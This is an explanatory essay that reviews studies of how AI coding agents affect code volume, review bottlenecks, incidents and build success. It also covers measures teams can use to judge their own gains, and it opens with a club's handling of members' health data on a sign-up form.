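| The app is wrong or down | Someone is missing from Sunday's list | A run leader can't find out about an allergy in an emergency |
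| Who would notice and repair it | Members would report a missing name, and a paper list would do | Probably nobody would notice a leak, and the secretary couldn't repair it |

The first version is reasonable for the secretary to run if the list is private and the builder's checks find no serious problem. The second is beyond what the secretary can safely manage, although it adds only one box and the form works as well as before. Health information also gets special protection under EU and UK data protection law, so the club needs a legal basis for collecting it and a safe place to keep it.

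The simplest solution is to remove the box and ask members to carry a card with their medical details and tell the run leader about anything urgent. If the club needs the notes online, it should have an engineer set up and test access rules that let only current run leaders read the notes. Either way, someone has to delete the notes that members have already entered, because removing the box from the form leaves them in the database.

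## Whether faster coding produces more working software

Almost any working sign-up form was a gain for the running club's secretary. The gain is harder to judge for a company that already employs programmers. Its agents clearly write more code, but the company needs to know how much of that code ends up in software that people use.

### More code, but only slightly more finished work

Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists, conducted the largest study of this question inside companies. Their data comes from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms. The events include code changes, calendar entries and tickets in Jira, a program for assigning and tracking tasks.

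Chen and Stratton used staggered difference-in-differences. Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so this method uses firms still without agents to estimate what would have happened at the others if they hadn't adopted them. Suppose firm A adopts agents in March, and its monthly pull requests rise from 100 to 140 by June. Firm B doesn't adopt agents until September, and its pull requests rise from 100 to 115 over the same months. Subtracting B's increase of 15 from A's increase of 40 leaves 25 as the estimated effect of the agents. From September, B can't be the comparison because agents affect its figures too.

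This works only if A would have grown at the same rate as B without agents. Chen and Stratton consider that plausible because the adoption date depends partly on how long security and legal approval take, which has little to do with a firm's growth. But a firm might buy agents at the same time as it hires engineers for a big new product, and the estimated effect of the agents would then include some of the engineers' work.

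Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved Jira issues, which firms close once the code is live, and completed "epics", which are whole projects or features. In the August version, neither rose significantly after firms adopted agents, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%. These counts could miss a gain if issues had become larger, so Chen and Stratton also used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time didn't change.

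A revision dated 14 November, with data up to August 2026, is more favourable to agents. Woodruff (2026) summarizes it in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version, 718 firms | November version, 655 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline significance |

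Better agents may explain the difference, but the set of firms also changed. People who cite the study as proof that agents add nothing to finished work are relying on the older version. Still, resolved issues rose less than half as much as pull requests.

Much of the extra code seems to get held up in review. In the November version, the time from submitting a pull request to approval rose by 56.1%, and reviewers left 38.6% more comments per change. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%, while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%.

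Jellyfish suggests other explanations. Engineers may use the time they save to do extra testing or reduce technical debt. That work benefits customers later but may not show up in a count of resolved issues. Companies may also give agents low-priority work, such as old minor bugs.

### A pipeline with two stages

Chen and Stratton explain their results with a model in which software needs both coding and review, and more of one can't easily make up for too little of the other. AI speeds up coding but can lower the quality of each draft, which makes review take longer.

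Suppose a team has 100 hours a week, and each change takes six hours to write and four to review.

| Situation | Hours to write | Hours to review | Changes finished per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| AI halves the writing time | 3 | 4 | 14.3 |
| The drafts also need 50% more review | 3 | 6 | 11.1 |
| Writing takes no time, but reviews stay long | 0 | 6 | 16.7 |

In the third row, the team writes each change twice as fast but finishes only 11% more changes. Even if the agent wrote code instantly, the team would finish only 67% more.

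The table assumes that engineers who spend less time writing can spend more time reviewing. If the team were limited to its original 40 hours of review a week, the longer reviews would hold it to 6.7 changes a week, fewer than before it had AI. This limit is realistic because reviewers usually need to know the code. Woodruff reports that the reviewer was already familiar with the code in 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data. Hiring more engineers therefore adds review capacity only slowly.

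Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimated how well extra code can substitute for human effort at the later stages. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. It is zero if extra code can't replace any human effort and infinite if it can replace all of it. Their estimate was 0.25. In a simple version of the model that gives code and human effort equal weight, this means

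output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−⅓)

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output to about 1.21, and unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. The equal weights are for illustration, but with other weights output still approaches a ceiling that only more human effort, or less need for it, can raise.

Demirer and colleagues based the estimate on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many developers in the same year would have been using AI privately. Agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code, increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. The figures come mostly from public code, so they may not apply to companies' private software.

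More releases don't necessarily mean more use, either. Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number had grown since mid-2025, quickly in some marketplaces and hardly at all in one, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release hadn't risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may be taking longer to find users, and the data don't show which.

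Chen and Stratton's November version simulates what would happen if review stopped being the bottleneck. According to Woodruff, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review keeps its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. These are simulation results, not forecasts to use for budgeting. Woodruff worries that executives will see the larger number and demand faster approvals, which teams can achieve by checking less.

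### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a firm that sells customer-support software and does not limit their use of AI tools. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

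AI probably caused a large part of this increase, but how much is unclear. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer began using AI, relative to colleagues in the same month. They estimate that AI made developers about 1.5 times as productive by this measure. The rest of the increase affected everyone at once, so it could have come from better models and review bots or from something unrelated. Two other statistical methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't adopted yet, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

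The gain seemed to depend on how much people used the tools. The quarter of developers who used AI most roughly tripled their output within nine months, while light users gained nothing. But productive developers may have more work to give an agent, so buying more AI for light users might not help.

He and colleagues found no sign that people were splitting their work into smaller pieces, which targets like this one tempt them to do. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. These checks don't measure how valuable the added code was to customers.

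The company's AI spending on its developers also rose. In April 2026 it spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code, or about $19 per pull request. The $19 is well under the cost of an hour of an engineer's time, but it excludes the time people spent on review.

This company dealt with its review bottleneck by relying less on human reviewers and more on AI, whereas reviews at the typical firm in Chen and Stratton's data became slower and more thorough. Its pull requests roughly tripled while its number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

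The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards, and Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer. These results offer some reassurance about quality, but teams reverse changes and report bugs only after someone notices a fault, so an exposed customer list would not appear in either measure until someone found it. Neither study counted outages or security breaches.

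### METR's trials of individual developers

By assigning AI use at random, experiments can avoid the problem of productive people choosing to use more of it. Cui and colleagues ran three such experiments in companies, using an earlier generation of AI tools. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that they found output rose by 26% on average, with larger gains for developers who had joined their company more recently.

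METR got the opposite result in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well. The developers listed tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards the developers still believed AI had made them about 20% faster, so a team shouldn't judge its tools by asking people whether they feel faster.

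That result no longer describes current tools. METR (2026) published a follow-up in February with data on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of them, in the follow-up | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 newly recruited developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

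METR's follow-up estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI, but both new confidence intervals include zero, so it doesn't prove a speedup. Michels and colleagues mistakenly describe the result as a continued slowdown. The mistake is easy to make because METR writes the result as a speedup of "-18%", where the minus sign means less time.

The true gain was probably larger than these estimates. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand, so the study missed some of the tasks with the largest gains. Others refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR considers the data an unreliable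 measure of AI's current effect and is redesigning the study.

A pilot that METR published in November 2026 compared two models on a single research task, so it can't show how much AI adds to a developer's ordinary work.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers in May 2026. The median respondent estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, though METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these estimates. One difficulty is that AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose an agent cuts the time to build an internal chart from 20 hours to two, making the developer ten times faster at that task. If the chart is worth only three hours of the developer's time, they would never have made it by hand, and the real gain is three hours minus two, or one hour.

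Anthropic's contributors now merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes individual researchers there more than twice as productive. That is a large gain, but the increase in code volume alone would greatly overstate it.

### How output, incidents and build success can all rise

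Surveys and data from software vendors seem to conflict on whether AI is making software delivery better or worse. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 people for its 2025 report. According to Scientific American, 90% of them used AI, and more than 80% thought it had made them more productive. DORA also linked AI use to faster but less stable delivery, with more releases that needed urgent repair.

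Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, reported much worse figures in 2026. Review time had risen by 441% and incidents per pull request by 243%. These figures come from records of ordinary work, so other changes at the companies may account for part of the increases. The rise in review time is about eight times the one Chen and Stratton found, which suggests that the two sources used different measures or covered different firms.

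CircleCI, which sells continuous integration, has the most encouraging recent data. It tracks how often builds succeed on the main branch, the shared version of the code from which teams release. In February, CircleCI (2026) reported that the success rate had dropped to 70.8%, its lowest in more than five years. CircleCI says the rate recovered to 76.7% by the second quarter, still below the mid-80s of 2023 and 2024. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), from the company's newsletter, Confident Commit, reports that the recovery continued into the third quarter, with faster builds and quicker repairs. Its data covers more than 22 million automated runs in August.

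Teams have sped up their experiments more than their releases. Between the first and third quarters, activity rose by 40% on feature branches, the separate copies where developers try out changes, and by 17% on main branches. The typical main branch still ran about 1.7 builds a day.

These trends are compatible because they measure different points in the process. An invented example shows how:

| One team, per quarter | Earlier | Later |
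|---|---|---|
| Changes that reach the build | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Changes that pass and go live | 700 (70%) | 1,200 (80%) |
| Live changes that cause an incident | 7 (1%) | 18 (1.5%) |

The team releases 71% more changes, and more of its builds succeed. But customers experience more than twice as many incidents, and the risk of each release has risen by half. Agents can cause this by fixing every fault the tests detect while adding others that no test covers.

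Incidents can also increase when each change is less likely to cause one. If the incident rate had fallen from 1% to 0.8%, the team would still have had about ten incidents instead of seven because it released so many more changes. Managers therefore can't tell from a rise in total outages whether each change has become riskier.

A low build success rate isn't necessarily bad. CircleCI describes failed builds as failed attempts to merge into production, but some builds fail because a test caught a bug before it reached customers. A team could also raise its success rate without improving its code, by deleting its strictest tests.

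CircleCI also says that elite teams have learned to turn extra code into more releases. In its annual report, the top 5% of teams increased activity on their main branches by 26%, while the median team's fell by 7%. But *More code, less delivery* notes that the average automated run in this top group lasted six seconds, too short for most serious testing. Some of these "teams" may be doing little more than running a trivial script very often.

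### New code and mature code

Many developers suspect that AI helps a lot with new code and very little with mature code. The strongest support comes from He and colleagues' company, where using AI raised a developer's pull requests by about 44% in repositories created since 2022. The increase in older repositories was only 12% and not statistically significant, but the difference between the two increases was significant.

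Such a difference is plausible because new code has fewer unwritten rules for an agent to break. The slowdown in METR's early trial is also consistent with this difference, since the developers were working on mature projects.

METR's follow-up fits less well with the idea that AI brings large gains on new code. The newly recruited developers, whose projects included smaller, newer and less mature ones, had an estimated gain of 4%, compared with 18% for the returning developers. If the idea were right, we would expect the reverse, but the confidence intervals overlap too much for this result to refute it.

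The apparent effect of a codebase's maturity may also come from other factors. At He and colleagues' company, the older code centred on a Ruby program from 2012, while the newer services used TypeScript, Python and Go. Agents may work better in those languages or in smaller repositories. Experts on an old codebase may also have less to gain because they already know where everything is, which would fit Cui and colleagues' finding of larger gains for recent joiners.

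The translation of Bun, an established program with unusually strong tests, shows that a codebase's age alone doesn't determine how well agents work on it. A mature codebase with excellent tests may therefore suit agents better than a new one with none. This is a guess, because none of these studies measured test quality, but a team can act on it by adding tests to an old system before expecting much from agents.

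Most models in Replit's ViBench study did worse at adding features to their own code than to a clean version of the app. A team that measures its gain in the first month of a project may therefore overestimate its gain in later months.

### Guardrails that go with better results

DORA's 2025 report found that AI use was associated with better results when teams worked in small batches, made good use of version control (which records every change and lets a team go back), and had a reliable internal platform for testing and releasing code. All three were good practice before AI.

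CircleCI found that teams ran more checks in each build during the months when their success rates recovered. In Chen and Stratton's data, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing, and bug reports didn't rise. The company that He and colleagues studied relied much more on automated review. It reversed more changes than before, but not a larger share of them, which makes it harder to attribute steady quality to human review.

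None of this proves that the guardrails caused the better results. A team that works in small batches probably also has experienced engineers, enough time and a manager who listens to them, and it might do well with AI even if it stopped working in small batches. Good results could also lead to better guardrails, since a team whose releases rarely fail has more time to improve its tests. To find out, a company could introduce a guardrail in a randomly chosen half of its teams and compare them with the rest after six months.

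Small changes are still a sensible first choice because they take little effort and are easier to review. If a team has to reverse one, it also loses less good work.

### What a team should measure for itself

Studies of other companies can't tell a team whether its own agents are worth the money. It can find out much more from a few measures that cover the whole path from request to use:

| Measure | What it can reveal |
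|---|---|
| Features that customers still use a month after release | Extra output that nobody wanted |
| Days from starting a change to releasing it, with the wait for review counted separately | A queue that cancels out faster coding |
| Share of releases that need a rollback or urgent fix | Riskier changes |
| Time to restore service after a failure | Code that nobody understands well enough to repair |
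| Share of changes that someone has to correct within 30 days | Work that only looked finished |
| AI charges plus all hours spent on writing, reviewing and fixing, per finished feature | Costs that moved from one person to another |

Lines of code, pull requests and the share of code written by AI can help explain a change in these figures, but they make poor goals because people can increase all three without helping a customer. Even a good measure becomes less reliable once someone's bonus depends on it.

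Little's law shows how a review queue slows delivery. In a stable system, the average time a change takes equals the number of changes in progress divided by the number finished per week. Confident Commit gives the example of a team that finishes ten changes a week and has 20 in progress, so each takes two weeks on average. If agents let the team start 40 at once but it still finishes ten a week, the average rises to four weeks. The team should then review some of the waiting changes before starting new ones.

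A team should start measuring at least two or three months before any large change in how it uses agents. Without that baseline, it can't tell whether a rise in incidents began with the agents. Small counts also vary by chance. A team that averages four incidents a quarter has about an 11% chance of having seven or more in a quarter when nothing has changed. The details of each incident will be more informative than the total.

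A team can run a small version of METR's trial. It lists 40 similar tasks, tosses a coin for each to decide whether to use an agent, and records the hours people spend on it, including review and later repairs. The team has to settle the list before the first toss and complete every task on it. Otherwise developers may drop the tasks they least want to do by hand, as METR's did, and the team will underestimate how much its agents help.
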